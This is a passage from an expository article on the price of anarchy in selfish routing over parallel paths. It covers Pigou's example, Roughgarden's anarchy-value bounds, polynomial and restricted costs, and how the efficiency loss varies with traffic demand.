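# The price of anarchy in selfish routing over three or more parallel paths, and the incentive mechanisms that change it

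## Parallel paths, selfish choice and the price of anarchy

Selfish routing is a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Many users travel between the same two points along several possible paths, and each user takes the path with the least delay for themselves. The delay on a path depends on how many users take it. A road slows down as cars fill it, and a queue lengthens as jobs arrive. Users have no reason to consider the delay they cause others, so their choices can produce more total delay than a coordinated assignment would, and the price of anarchy measures how much more.

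The simplest setting is a set of K parallel paths, which are separate routes with the same start, the same end and no road in common. Examples include three bridges over one river and eight identical servers that share one stream of jobs. Researchers have used this setting to model roads, queues and travellers who pool the information they pick up on the way. The effect of adding paths varies considerably among the three. For the travellers who share information, for example, the loss grows with K.

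### The model

The demand is the total amount of traffic that must make the trip, and a flow divides the demand among the K paths. Each path has a travel cost c(x), the time or expense for each user when the path carries an amount x of traffic. The cost may be constant or rise with x. An affine cost has the form ax + b, where b is the cost on an empty path and ax is the cost added by congestion. Everyone on a path bears the same cost, so a path carrying x contributes x·c(x), and the total cost of a flow is the sum of these amounts over all the paths.

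In most of the theory, each user is negligibly small, like one car among thousands, so one user's change of path does not affect travel costs. A large user, such as a haulier with a tenth of all the lorries, does affect them. Models differ on whether a large user can split its traffic over several paths or must send it all along one.

In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), the British road researcher Wardrop set out two criteria for how a given flow of vehicles might divide among several routes between one origin and one destination. Under the first, journey times are equal on all the routes in use, and no vehicle would be quicker on an unused route. Under the second, the average journey time is as low as possible. He thought equal times quite likely in practice, because drivers would keep switching until none could gain by it, though he conceded that comfort and the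 state of the road also influence drivers. A flow that meets the first criterion is an equilibrium (often called a "Wardrop equilibrium"), and a flow with the lowest total journey time is an optimum.

An equilibrium exists if the travel costs are continuous and never fall as traffic grows. *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2002) credits this result to Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, who also showed in 1956 that all equilibria have the same total cost.

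The optimum obeys a similar rule with different numbers in it. Adding a sliver of traffic to a path raises the total cost by the path's marginal cost, which is the derivative of x·c(x):

marginal cost = c(x) + x·c′(x)

The term c(x) is the cost that the new traffic itself bears, and x·c′(x) is the extra delay it causes to the traffic already there. At an optimum, all used paths have the same marginal cost and no unused path has a lower one, since otherwise moving a little traffic to a path with a lower marginal cost would reduce the total. When x·c(x) is convex (its slope never falls), as it is for affine costs, any flow that meets this condition is optimal. As Roughgarden and Tardos observe, optimal and selfish flows differ essentially only in the term x·c′(x), which selfish users ignore.

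### Pigou's example

The standard example has two parallel paths and a total traffic demand of 1. One is a wide road that takes 1 unit of time however many people use it. The other is a narrow road that takes x units, where x is the traffic on it, so it is very quick when nearly empty and as slow as the wide road when everyone uses it.

If some users are on the wide road, then x is below 1, so the narrow road has a lower cost and any of them gains by moving to it. Users stop moving only when x = 1. Both roads then have a cost of 1, so nobody gains by changing, and the total cost of this equilibrium is 1.

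Now let a planner put x on the narrow road and 1 − x on the wide one. The total cost is

x·x + (1 − x)·1 = x² − x + 1

The derivative, 2x − 1, is zero at x = 1/2, where the total is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The marginal costs, 1 on the wide road and 2x on the narrow one, are also equal at x = 1/2. Dividing the equilibrium cost by the optimal cost gives 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3, so the total under selfish choice is a third higher than the optimum.

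At equilibrium, traffic on the narrow road has a delay of 1 per unit and adds another 1 per unit to the delays of everyone else. The equilibrium is inefficient because a user who moved to the wide road would spare the others that added delay and be no worse off, but has no reason to move. Nobody is worse off at the optimum than at equilibrium, since half the users still have a delay of 1 and the other half have a delay of 1/2. But the optimum would not last, because everyone on the wide road could halve their delay by switching to the narrow one.

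The costs 1 and x were a later addition to the economist A. C. Pigou's example. In the 1920 edition of *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou described carts on two roads and remarked that moving a few of them could greatly relieve one road while burdening the other only slightly. McDonald (2013) reprints the whole passage in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*. Pigou used the example to argue that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much. Frank Knight, replying in 1924, described one road as broad but badly surfaced and the other as good but narrow, a description that has been used since, and showed that the example did not support Pigou's claim. Pigou dropped it from his second edition, and transport economists took it up again only in the 1950s. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, presents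 the version with costs 1 and x and calls it "essentially due to Pigou".

The result depends on the users being small. Suppose instead that n equal users share the demand, and each can split its traffic between the two roads. A user who sends y along the narrow road and the remaining 1/n − y along the wide one has a total delay of y·x + (1/n − y). Raising y changes this delay at the rate x + y − 1, where the y term appears because the user's extra traffic slows the traffic it already has on the narrow road. At equilibrium this rate is zero for every user, so each sends y = 1/(n + 1) along the narrow road, which carries n/(n + 1) of the traffic. A single user bears all the delay and so picks the optimum, with a total delay of 3/4. The total is 7/9 with two users and about 0.92 with ten, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The survey *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) cites a general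 theorem by Haurie and Marcotte that the equilibrium of a network game with finitely many players converges to the Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players increases.

### One instance and the worst case

The ratio 4/3 comes from one instance with two particular paths and a particular demand. Other instances lose less. Take three paths with costs x, x + 1/2 and 1, and a demand of 1. At equilibrium, 3/4 of the traffic takes the first path and 1/4 takes the second. Both paths cost 3/4, so the third, which costs 1, stays empty. The optimum puts 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the traffic on the three paths, which makes the marginal cost 1 on each. Its total cost is 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/4 = 11/16, compared with 3/4 at equilibrium, so the ratio is 12/11, or about 1.09. Wardrop also found, in a hypothetical example with three routes, that the advantage of the best division over equal journey times was "not very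 great".

The price of anarchy, in its cost form, is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost at the optimum, maximised over a whole class of cases. It is at least 1, and lower is better. Both examples above belong to the class with affine costs, so the price of anarchy of that class cannot be below 4/3; Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it is exactly 4/3, in networks of any shape. This is a ceiling and no forecast. A town whose roads have affine costs may lose a third, a tenth or nothing at all. (Some authors also use the term for the ratio of a single instance, which makes it worth checking what a quoted figure refers to.)

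The word "worst" in the definition comes from a model in which some equilibria are worse than others. In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) studied finitely many users who each place a load on one of several parallel links, and they measured the outcome for the group by the expected load on the busiest link. Suppose there are two identical links and two users with a load of 1 each. If the users take separate links, they are in equilibrium and the busiest link carries 1. They are also in equilibrium if each picks a link by tossing a fair coin, because neither can do better by choosing differently while the other tosses a coin. Half the time they pick the same link, which then carries 2, so the expected load on the busiest link is 3/2. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou judged the system by its worst equilibrium because they wanted to measure how much is lost without any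 coordination, and the two users would need coordination to end up reliably on separate links.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou originally called their measure the coordination ratio. Papadimitriou coined the term "price of anarchy" in 2001, and *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), the journal version of their work, adopted it. In the meantime, Roughgarden and Tardos had applied the measure to total travel time with negligibly small users, the setting of Pigou's example. All equilibria in that setting have the same total travel time, so the choice of equilibrium doesn't affect the measure.

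### Costs and welfare

Trips often bring users benefits as well as costs. The natural measure is then welfare, which is total benefits minus total costs, and the optimum is the flow with the highest welfare. The welfare form of the price of anarchy is the welfare at the worst equilibrium divided by the optimal welfare, minimised over the class. It is at most 1, and higher is better. The literature uses both the cost and welfare forms, and some authors invert the welfare ratio, so "1/3" in one paper and "3" in another can describe similar losses.

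Both forms can appear in a single paper. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives a bound of at most 5/2 for congestion games with affine costs, in which finitely many users each choose a set of shared resources, such as the roads that make up a route. The total cost at equilibrium is therefore at most 5/2 times the optimum. The paper also gives a bound of at least 1/2 for "valid utility games", a family that includes games in which firms decide where to open facilities, so an equilibrium in these games secures at least half of the best attainable value.

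However, inverting a welfare ratio does not give the cost ratio. If every user in Pigou's example gains a benefit of 5/4 from arriving, with the same two roads and demand, welfare is 5/4 − 1 = 1/4 at the equilibrium and 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 at the optimum. The welfare ratio is therefore 1/2, while the cost ratio is still 4/3. If the benefit is 10, the welfare ratio rises to about 0.97. If it is 1, the ratio is zero, because the delay at equilibrium equals the benefit of the trip. The roads and the delays are the same in all three cases, so a welfare figure from one model and a cost figure from another are poor evidence about which model's users waste more.

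### Three tests for a mechanism

A mechanism is a rule that changes what users pay, what they know or what they may use, and is meant to bring the outcome of their selfish choices closer to the optimum. There are three tests of a mechanism besides how much it improves that outcome.

- **Participation** (also "individual rationality"): no user does worse by taking part than by staying out.
- **Incentive compatibility**: no user gains by hiding their type, which is the private information the mechanism relies on, such as how much an hour of delay costs that user.
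- **Budget balance**: the payments collected equal the payments handed out, so the mechanism needs no subsidy and keeps no surplus.

Pigou's example shows how these conditions apply. Let every user of the narrow road pay 1/4, and let every user of the wide road receive 1/4. The narrow road now costs x + 1/4 and the wide road 3/4, and the two are equal at x = 1/2, which is the optimum. The budget balances, but only because the two groups are the same size there. Every user bears a cost of 3/4 instead of 1, so participation also holds if staying out means returning to the old equilibrium. Incentive compatibility holds trivially because the users are identical and have no private information to misreport. It is much harder to secure when users differ. For example, if the charge for the narrow road rose with the value that each driver declared for an hour saved, every driver would have a reason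 to declare a low one.

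## Congested paths: what the form of the costs and the number of paths each decide

With affine costs, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in a network of any shape, and Pigou's two roads already reach that ceiling. Roughgarden showed that for other classes of cost, too, the ceiling depends on how steeply the costs can rise with traffic and not on the layout of the network. The result holds under weak conditions, mainly that x·c(x) is convex for every cost in the class. A city grid with thousands of junctions therefore has the same ceiling as a set of parallel paths with the same class of costs. The number of paths still matters for some classes, which only approach their ceiling as paths are added, while others reach it with two.

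### The anarchy value

Roughgarden measures the steepness of a cost function c by building a version of Pigou's example around it. The example has two parallel paths and a chosen amount of traffic r. The first path has cost c, and the second has a constant cost of c(r). At equilibrium, all the traffic can take the first path, because both paths then cost c(r) and nobody gains by switching. The total cost is r·c(r).

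A planner would move traffic to the constant path until the marginal cost on the first path had fallen to c(r). Let λ be the fraction of the traffic that stays on the first path, so that

marginal cost at λr = c(r)

and let μ = c(λr)/c(r), which is the new cost on the first path as a share of the old one. The planner's total is

λr·c(λr) + (1 − λ)r·c(r) = [λμ + (1 − λ)]·r·c(r)

and the ratio of equilibrium to optimum is therefore 1/[λμ + (1 − λ)]. The anarchy value of c is the highest ratio obtainable by varying r. (For many costs the ratio changes with r, which is one reason why losses vary with demand.) The anarchy value of a class, written α, is the highest value among its costs. For c(x) = x, both λ and μ are 1/2 at every r, which gives 1/(1/4 + 1/2) = 4/3.

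### Why more paths cannot do worse

The anarchy value is defined as the highest price of anarchy that two paths can reach when one of them may have a constant cost. The harder half of the theorem is proving that no network exceeds it. Roughgarden's proof covers all networks, but it is easiest to follow on parallel paths. Let path i carry x_i at equilibrium and y_i at the optimum.

1. **Scale the equilibrium traffic down.** On each path, find the fraction λ_i at which the marginal cost of λ_i·x_i equals the old cost c_i(x_i). The scaled amounts need not add up to the demand, so they are not a flow. They serve only as a point of comparison.

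2. **Bound the optimum from below.** Marginal cost never falls as traffic grows. Going from λ_i·x_i up to y_i therefore adds at least c_i(x_i) per unit of traffic, and going down to y_i saves at most that much. In both cases

   y_i·c_i(y_i) ≥ λ_i·x_i·c_i(λ_i·x_i) + (y_i − λ_i·x_i)·c_i(x_i)

3. **Regroup.** With μ_i defined as before, the right-hand side equals

   [λ_i·μ_i + (1 − λ_i)]·x_i·c_i(x_i) + (y_i − x_i)·c_i(x_i)

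   The square bracket is at least 1/α, by the definition of the anarchy value.

4. **Drop the remainder.** Add up over all paths. The leftover terms (y_i − x_i)·c_i(x_i) compare the optimal and equilibrium flows with every cost frozen at its equilibrium level. At those frozen costs, every equilibrium user is already on a cheapest path, so no other division of the same demand is cheaper and the remainder cannot be negative. Without it, the inequality reads: optimal total ≥ equilibrium total ÷ α.

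The number of paths appears nowhere in the argument. The three-path example from the previous section, with costs x, x + 1/2 and 1, shows where a typical case falls short of the bound. Its equilibrium total is 24/32, so by the theorem the optimum is at least 18/32. The actual optimum is 22/32. Of the 4/32 difference, 1/32 arises because selfish routing wastes less with the cost x + 1/2 than with x. Another 2/32 is the remainder dropped in step 4, which is positive because the optimum uses a path that cost too much to be used at equilibrium. The last 1/32 is the slack in step 2. In Pigou's example all of these gaps are zero.

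An earlier proof by Roughgarden and Tardos for affine costs used the same idea with a single scaling factor. Half of an affine equilibrium flow is the best way to carry half the demand. It costs at least a quarter of the equilibrium total, and adding the other half of the demand costs at least half of that total, so the optimum is at least three quarters of the equilibrium. A single factor doesn't work when paths have different powers. The factor is 1/2 for a path costing x but 1/√3, or about 0.58, for a path costing x², so Roughgarden had to scale each path separately.

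### Steeper costs, larger losses

Suppose that Pigou's narrow road costs x^p instead of x, while the wide road still costs 1 and the demand is 1. The equilibrium doesn't change. Everyone takes the narrow road, and the total is 1. The marginal cost on the narrow road is now (p + 1)·x^p, and it equals 1 when

x = (p + 1)^(−1/p)

The narrow road then costs only 1/(p + 1) per user, and the optimal total is

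x/(p + 1) + (1 − x) = 1 − p·(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p)

The price of anarchy for polynomial costs of degree at most p, with no negative coefficients, is 1 divided by this quantity.

| Highest power p | Optimal traffic on the narrow road | Optimal total cost | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (affine) | 0.500 | 0.750 | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 |
| 2 (quadratic) | 0.577 | 0.615 | 1.626 |
| 3 (cubic) | 0.630 | 0.528 | 1.896 |
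| 4 | 0.669 | 0.465 | 2.151 |
| 10 | 0.787 | 0.285 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.055 | 18.3 |

In the last row, where p = 100, a planner who sends 4.5% of the traffic along the wide road cuts the cost for everyone else from 1 to about 0.01. For large p, the share that has to move is roughly (ln p)/p, and the cost of those trips makes up most of the optimal total, so the price of anarchy grows in proportion to p/ln p. It therefore has no upper limit if costs can be arbitrarily steep. It also has no upper limit for queueing delays, which rise sharply as traffic approaches capacity, unless demand stays some margin below capacity.

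A polynomial cost function with several terms can raise the price of anarchy no higher than its highest power alone can. Roughgarden splits a road with cost x² + 3x + 1, for instance, into three consecutive roads with costs x², 3x and 1, which leaves every traveller's total cost unchanged. The anarchy value of a·x^i does not depend on a and rises with i, so the highest power determines the upper bound.

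Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, derive the same formula with a shorter argument that also explains why the planner's savings are limited. Suppose the planner wants to cut the cost on a crowded path by a fraction t. If the cost has degree p, reducing the traffic to a fraction x of its old level leaves at least x^p of the old cost. The planner must therefore remove at least 1 − (1 − t)^(1/p) of the path's traffic, and that traffic will cost at least as much on other paths as it did before. The new total is then at least 1 − t·(1 − t)^(1/p) of the old one. This bound is lowest at t = p/(p + 1), which gives the formula above. For affine costs the bound is 1 − t(1 − t), and its minimum is 3/4, at t = 1/2.

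### When two paths are enough

The two-path example needs a path whose cost does not depend on its traffic. Affine and polynomial cost functions include constants, so for those classes two paths are enough to reach the maximum price of anarchy, and adding more paths cannot raise it.

A class without constant costs may still be able to approximate one with many parallel paths. Suppose every path has the same cost, which equals 1 when the path is empty and rises with traffic. If a fixed amount of traffic spreads over enough of these paths, each carries very little and its cost stays close to 1. Roughgarden used this construction to prove that the price of anarchy on parallel paths can approach the ceiling whenever the class contains, for every positive number, a cost that equals that number on an empty path.

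A simple family shows how the imitation improves with K. One path costs x, the other K − 1 paths cost 1 + x each, and the demand is 1. At equilibrium everyone takes the first path and bears a cost of 1, which is also the cost of each empty path. Now let a planner put y on each of the other paths and x on the first. The marginal costs are 1 + 2y and 2x, and setting them equal gives x = y + 1/2. The traffic must add up to 1, so

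y = 1/(2K) and x = (K + 1)/(2K)

The optimal total is

x² + (K − 1)(y + y²) = (3K + 1)/(4K)

and the ratio of equilibrium to optimum is 4K/(3K + 1). That is 8/7 for two paths, 6/5 for three and about 1.29 for ten, and it tends to 4/3. Progress is slow near the end, as it takes 45 paths to come within 0.01 of the ceiling.

The equilibrium cost in this family stays at 1 for every K, so adding paths makes no trip slower. The optimal total falls from 7/8 to 5/6 and on towards 3/4. The ratio worsens because a planner could use the extra paths, which selfish users leave empty. More generally, adding a parallel path never slows anyone down. Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every journey longer, needs a more complex network. Cheng and Jiang cite a 2006 result by Milchtaich that the paradox cannot occur in a two-terminal network built entirely by joining roads in series and in parallel.

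If the only available costs are x and 1 + x, the price of anarchy can approach 4/3 only with many paths. With n paths of cost x and K − n of cost 1 + x, the ratio is highest when demand is n, where it equals 4K/(3K + n). For a given K, this is largest when n = 1, so the ratio for two paths never exceeds 8/7. Roughgarden's illustration allows x together with a(1 + x) for every positive a, but it omits a restriction it needs. With one path of each kind and a demand of a, the ratio is 4(1 + a)/(3 + 4a), which also tends to 4/3 as a shrinks, because such light traffic hardly raises the cost of the second path. Many paths are necessary only if a restriction, such as a fixed demand of 1, rules out this scaling.

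For some classes of cost functions, the price of anarchy cannot reach its upper bound on single parallel roads. If every road has cost 1 + x, for example, parallel roads are identical and selfish users split optimally among them. But k such roads in a row have a total cost of k(1 + x), so the price of anarchy can still approach 4/3 on separate routes made of different numbers of roads.

### Costs with no fixed part

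Pigou's example and the family above both pair a path that is free when empty with one that is not. If every path instead costs ax, where the constant a can differ between paths, there is no loss. The marginal cost of each path is then 2ax, twice its cost, so an equilibrium that equalizes the paths' costs also equalizes their marginal costs and is therefore optimal. For example, a demand of 7 over paths costing x, 2x and 4x divides into 4, 2 and 1, and every path has a cost of 4 and a marginal cost of 8. The ratio is 1 for any number of paths. Roughgarden and Tardos note that this holds in any other network with such costs, and credit the result to Dafermos and Sparrow (1969).

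The same reasoning applies to all parallel roads that differ only in width, where the cost depends on the traffic per lane. When the costs on these roads are equal, the traffic per lane and the marginal costs are equal too. The loss comes from paths that have the same travel cost but differ in their sensitivity to an extra user.

Costs with different powers create a little of that difference even without a fixed part. Take two paths costing x and x², with a demand of 2. At equilibrium each carries 1 and costs 1, but the marginal costs are 2 and 3. A planner would move about 0.13 units of traffic from the second path to the first, which lowers the total cost from 2 to about 1.935, a ratio of 1.033. The anarchy value for quadratic costs is 1.626, a ceiling too far above this ratio to be a useful guide here. Roughgarden left open the true ceiling for costs that start from zero.

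When path costs are polynomials with no constant term, the price of anarchy is 1.0355 if the highest power is 2, 1.0982 if it is 3 and 1.1676 if it is 4. Dumrauf and Gairing (2006), in *Price of Anarchy for Polynomial Wardrop Games*, proved that these values are upper bounds and conjectured that some example reaches them. Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, proved the conjecture and showed that parallel paths are enough to reach the bounds.

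### Paths of comparable length

Pigou's wide road has a cost of 1 when empty and his narrow road has a cost of 0, so the ratio between them is infinite. Benita and colleagues compare this to a choice between the direct way to work and a trip round the globe. They ask what happens if the empty-road costs of the available paths differ by a factor of at most 1 + θ.

For parallel paths with costs of the form ax^p + b, the worst case is Pigou's example with the same fixed time added to both roads. Let θ = 1 and p = 1, and add 1 to each road, so that the costs are 1 + x and 2. The added time does not change anyone's choice. It raises the equilibrium total from 1 to 2 and the optimum from 3/4 to 7/4, and the ratio falls from 4/3 to 8/7. Adding 1/θ instead of 1 gives the general formula:

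price of anarchy = (1 + θ) ÷ [1 + θ − θ·p·(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p)]

This never exceeds 1 + θ, and it returns to the ordinary ceiling as θ grows without limit.

The restriction also makes the network's layout matter again. Selfish routing can lose considerably more efficiency when paths share some of their roads than when they are parallel, as the two middle columns of this table show.

| Highest power | No fixed part, any network | Empty costs within a factor of 2, parallel paths | Empty costs within a factor of 2, any network | No restriction |
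|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.143 | 1.207 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 1.036 | 1.238 | 1.385 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 1.098 | 1.309 | 1.548 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 1.168 | 1.365 | 1.699 | 2.151 |

The fourth row matters most in practice because road engineers commonly use the US Bureau of Public Roads formula, in which travel time rises with the fourth power of traffic. For such roads, the worst possible loss falls from 115% to 70% if the paths have comparable lengths, and to 37% if they are also separate.

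Benita and colleagues chose the factor of 2 after studying Singapore schoolchildren who wore location sensors in 2016. They compared each child's route to school with the quickest route on empty roads, using about 34,000 morning trips. For close to 80% of commuters, the chosen route would have taken less than twice as long as the quickest one. This is decent evidence that people rule out very long detours, though the data come from one compact city and the finding doesn't directly apply to the remaining fifth.

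### Tolerant drivers and other measures of loss

Layout matters again if drivers do not insist on the fastest path. Cheng and Jiang consider drivers who accept any route that takes up to 1 + ε times as long as the fastest, which would let a navigation app steer some of them. On parallel paths, this tolerance can lower total travel time from the ordinary equilibrium by a fraction of about ε at most, so a 1% tolerance saves at most roughly 1%. In general networks with cost functions of degree p, the reduction can be as large as about √(pε). Ten copies of Pigou's two roads, one after another, show the difference. If each driver takes the wide road in just one of the ten stages, and the drivers spread themselves evenly across the stages, everyone's route is about 1% slower than the fastest available, yet the total is 9% below the equilibrium. Each driver gives up the faster road at one stage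 and saves time at the other nine because other drivers have given it up there.

All of these figures use total cost, or equivalently the average cost per user. Kleer (2022), in *Price of anarchy for parallel link networks with generalized mean objective*, shows how the ceiling on parallel paths changes under other averages. He raises each user's cost to a power s, averages the results and takes the s-th root, so a high s gives more weight to the slowest trips. Because each user takes a single path, raising every path's cost to the power s doesn't change the equilibrium, and the new measure is the s-th root of the ordinary average of these raised costs. A cost of degree p therefore behaves like one of degree ps. If A(p) is the price of anarchy in the first table, the new ceiling is A(ps)^(1/s). With affine costs and s = 2, it is the square root of 1.626, or about 1.28.

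As s tends to zero, the measure becomes the geometric mean and the ceiling rises to about 1.44^p, a result that Vinci and colleagues had reached by another method. As s grows without limit, only the slowest trip counts, and the ceiling falls to 1 because no planner can make every trip faster than at equilibrium. Doing so would mean moving traffic off every path in use, and the unused paths are too slow to take it.

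That last result depends on users being small. If users are large and cannot split their traffic, and some may use only certain paths, the loss for the slowest user has no fixed ceiling even with affine costs. Average cost is less sensitive to these conditions. Kleer cites a 2010 result by Fotakis that the ceilings in the first table also hold for equal, indivisible users who can all choose any of the parallel paths. When each user may choose from only some of the paths, the ceiling for affine costs rises to 5/2, the same as for congestion games in general.

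## How the loss changes with the amount of traffic

The ceilings in the last section assume both the worst roads and the worst demand, but on real roads the demand changes from hour to hour, and the loss changes with it. On Pigou's two roads, the loss reaches a third only at a demand of exactly 1. Up to a demand of 1/2, selfish users and a planner both send everyone along the narrow road, so there is no loss. Above a demand of 1, every extra user takes the wide road in both cases. At such a demand r, the equilibrium total is r and the optimal total is r − 1/4, so the ratio falls to 1.026 at a demand of 10.

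### When each path comes into use

For K parallel paths with affine costs, a few formulas give the loss at every amount of traffic. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga, 2012) sets them out as groundwork for a scheme that alters travel costs. Let path i cost a_i·x + b_i when it carries traffic x, and number the paths in increasing order of b_i, the cost when empty. Let w_i = 1/a_i be the width of path i, the amount of traffic that raises its cost by 1. Paths with the same b_i merge into one wider path.

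Selfish users start using path j when every cheaper path has become as costly as path j is when empty. Path i reaches a cost of b_j when it carries (b_j − b_i)·w_i, so path j opens at a demand of

r_j = (b_j − b_1)·w_1 + (b_j − b_2)·w_2 + … + (b_j − b_{j−1})·w_{j−1}

A planner compares marginal costs instead. The marginal cost of path i is 2a_i·x + b_i, which reaches b_j with half as much traffic on the path, so the planner starts using path j when demand reaches r_j/2. The width of path j affects neither threshold.

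Now let W_j be the total width of the first j paths, and let B_j = b_1·w_1 + … + b_j·w_j. When selfish users are on exactly j paths, each of them bears a cost of (r + B_j)/W_j, and

equilibrium total = (r² + B_j·r)/W_j, for r from r_j to r_{j+1}

When the planner uses exactly j paths,

optimal total = (r² + B_j·r)/W_j − S_j, for r from r_j/2 to r_{j+1}/2

S_j is the sum of (b_i − b_h)²·w_h·w_i over every pair of paths h and i among the first j, divided by 4W_j. This equals W_j/4 times the variance of the empty costs, weighted by width. S_j depends on how far apart the empty costs are but not on the demand. Selfish choice therefore wastes exactly S_j at every demand for which selfish users and the planner use the same j paths.

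The halving also holds in networks of other shapes. When costs are affine, a road's marginal cost at traffic x equals its ordinary cost at traffic 2x, so half of an equilibrium flow is the best way to carry half the demand, as in the proof by Roughgarden and Tardos. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2019) uses this rule to study how the ratio changes with demand.

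### Three roads at different demands

For example, suppose three roads of width 1 have costs x, 1 + x and 2 + x. Selfish users open the second road at a demand of r_2 = 1 and the third at r_3 = 2 + 1 = 3, while a planner opens them at 0.5 and 1.5. The waste S_j is 0 with one road in use, 1/8 with two and 1/2 with three.

| Demand | Equilibrium flow | Equilibrium total | Optimal flow | Optimal total | Ratio |
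|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.875 | 8/7 ≈ 1.143 |
| 1.5 | 1.25, 0.25, 0 | 1.875 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.75 | 1.071 |
| 1.9 | 1.45, 0.45, 0 | 2.755 | 1.13, 0.63, 0.13 | 2.603 | 1.058 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 5.5 | 12/11 ≈ 1.091 |
| 6 | 3, 2, 1 | 18 | 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 17.5 | 1.029 |
| 30 | 11, 10, 9 | 330 | 10.5, 10, 9.5 | 329.5 | 1.002 |

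The ratio peaks at the two demands where selfish users are about to start using another road. Just before each peak, they still crowd onto the old roads, although the planner starts using the new one at a lower demand. After the peak, the new road takes part of any further increase in demand, so the equilibrium cost rises more slowly.

At a demand of 3, every user has a cost of 2 at equilibrium. To reach the optimum, the planner moves half a unit of traffic from the first road to the third and leaves the second unchanged. The costs on the three roads are then 1.5, 2 and 2.5, so users on the third road are worse off than at equilibrium. In Pigou's example no user is worse off, so it slightly understates how hard it is to persuade drivers to accept the optimum.

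Cominetti and colleagues proved that the pattern of peaks holds generally for affine costs. Between two demands at which the set of cheapest paths changes, the ratio either moves in one direction or falls and then rises, so it is highest at one of those two demands. On parallel paths, a path stays in use as demand grows once users start taking it, and there are at most K − 1 peaks. In networks of other shapes, the number of times the set of cheapest paths changes can be exponential in the size of the network.

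More paths can therefore mean more peaks, but the height of a peak depends on the paths' widths. With two paths, the first of which takes no time when empty, the peak is 8/7 for equal widths and approaches 4/3 as the second path becomes much wider than the first. Christodoulou and colleagues attribute a high price of anarchy to such paths, which are far wider than all the quicker ones together. Suppose a town builds nine more copies of the third road above, making twelve roads. Up to a demand of 3, selfish users ignore every copy, so the equilibrium doesn't change. The planner would use them all, and the optimal total at a demand of 3 falls from 5.5 to about 4.94. The peak at that demand rises from 1.09 to 1.22 and becomes the higher of the two.

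Unlike the ratio, the absolute waste never falls as traffic grows on parallel paths with affine costs. In the three-road network it rises from 0 to 1/8 and then to 1/2, where it stays. Let L(r) be the cost per user at equilibrium when demand is r. One more unit of demand adds L(r) + r·L′(r) to the equilibrium total and, by the halving rule, L(2r) to the optimal total. Each newly opened path makes L rise less steeply, so L(2r) cannot exceed L(r) + r·L′(r). The ratio improves in heavy traffic only because a fixed waste becomes a smaller part of a growing total.

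### Light and heavy traffic

The three-road network is efficient at low demand and nearly efficient at high demand. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *When is selfish routing bad?*, proved that the same holds for networks of any shape and a wide range of costs, including all polynomials. This is compatible with the 4/3 ceiling for affine costs. For any given demand, one can design two affine roads that reach the ceiling, but once the roads are fixed, the ratio approaches 1 as demand grows without limit or falls toward zero.

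When one path has a lower latency when empty than all the others, selfish users and the planner both send a small demand entirely along that path, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1. The light-traffic result is less obvious when several paths tie for the lowest latency, for instance because all of them have zero latency when empty, since the selfish and optimal flows can then differ at every demand.

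The general theorem compares the cost of each path with a benchmark function c(x). On parallel paths it has three conditions:

- The benchmark is "regularly varying", which means that c(tx)/c(t) approaches a finite, positive limit for every fixed x. Here t tends to zero for the light-traffic result and to infinity for the heavy-traffic one.
- The cost of each path divided by the benchmark also approaches a limit, which may be infinite.
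- The smallest of these limits is positive and finite.

Roughly, the conditions ensure that the paths carrying nearly all the traffic have costs close to multiples of one power of x. Selfish choice is then nearly optimal, for the same reason that it is exactly optimal on paths with cost ax. The ratio also tends to 1 as traffic grows whenever the cost of at least one path stays below some fixed level, as it does on Pigou's wide road.

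How quickly the ratio approaches 1 depends on the powers in the travel-time functions. For two roads with travel times x and x², the ratio is about 1 + M/4 when the demand M is small and about 1 + 0.089/√M when it is large. The ratio peaks at about 1.0355 near a demand of 1, even though both roads are in use at every demand and so neither ever opens. The rule that peaks occur when a road opens holds only for affine travel times. In light traffic the x² road is faster and carries most of the users, and in heavy traffic the x road does.

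Convergence can be very slow when the powers are close together. On roads with travel times x³ and x⁴, the price of anarchy's excess over 1 eventually shrinks in proportion to M^(−1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much traffic. No road could carry such an increase, so the heavy-traffic theorem is of little use for predicting the loss at rush hour on roads like these.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues conclude that in heavy traffic a planner with elaborate tolls would gain little over letting everyone take the fastest path. This is true of the gain as a share of total travel time, but the absolute gain can keep growing with traffic. On the roads with travel times x and x², as demand rises from 2 to 110, the loss falls from 3.3% to 0.8% of the optimal total travel time but grows from 0.065 to about 85 in absolute terms.

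### Costs that never settle down

Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and Scarsini (2016) showed in *On the Price of Anarchy of Highly Congested Nonatomic Network Games* that the heavy-traffic result can fail with only two parallel paths if their costs grow irregularly. In their simplest example, one path costs x when it carries traffic x, and the other path's cost rises in steps. If the steps double, the second path costs 1 for traffic above 1/2 and up to 1, 2 for traffic up to 2, 4 for traffic up to 4, and so on.

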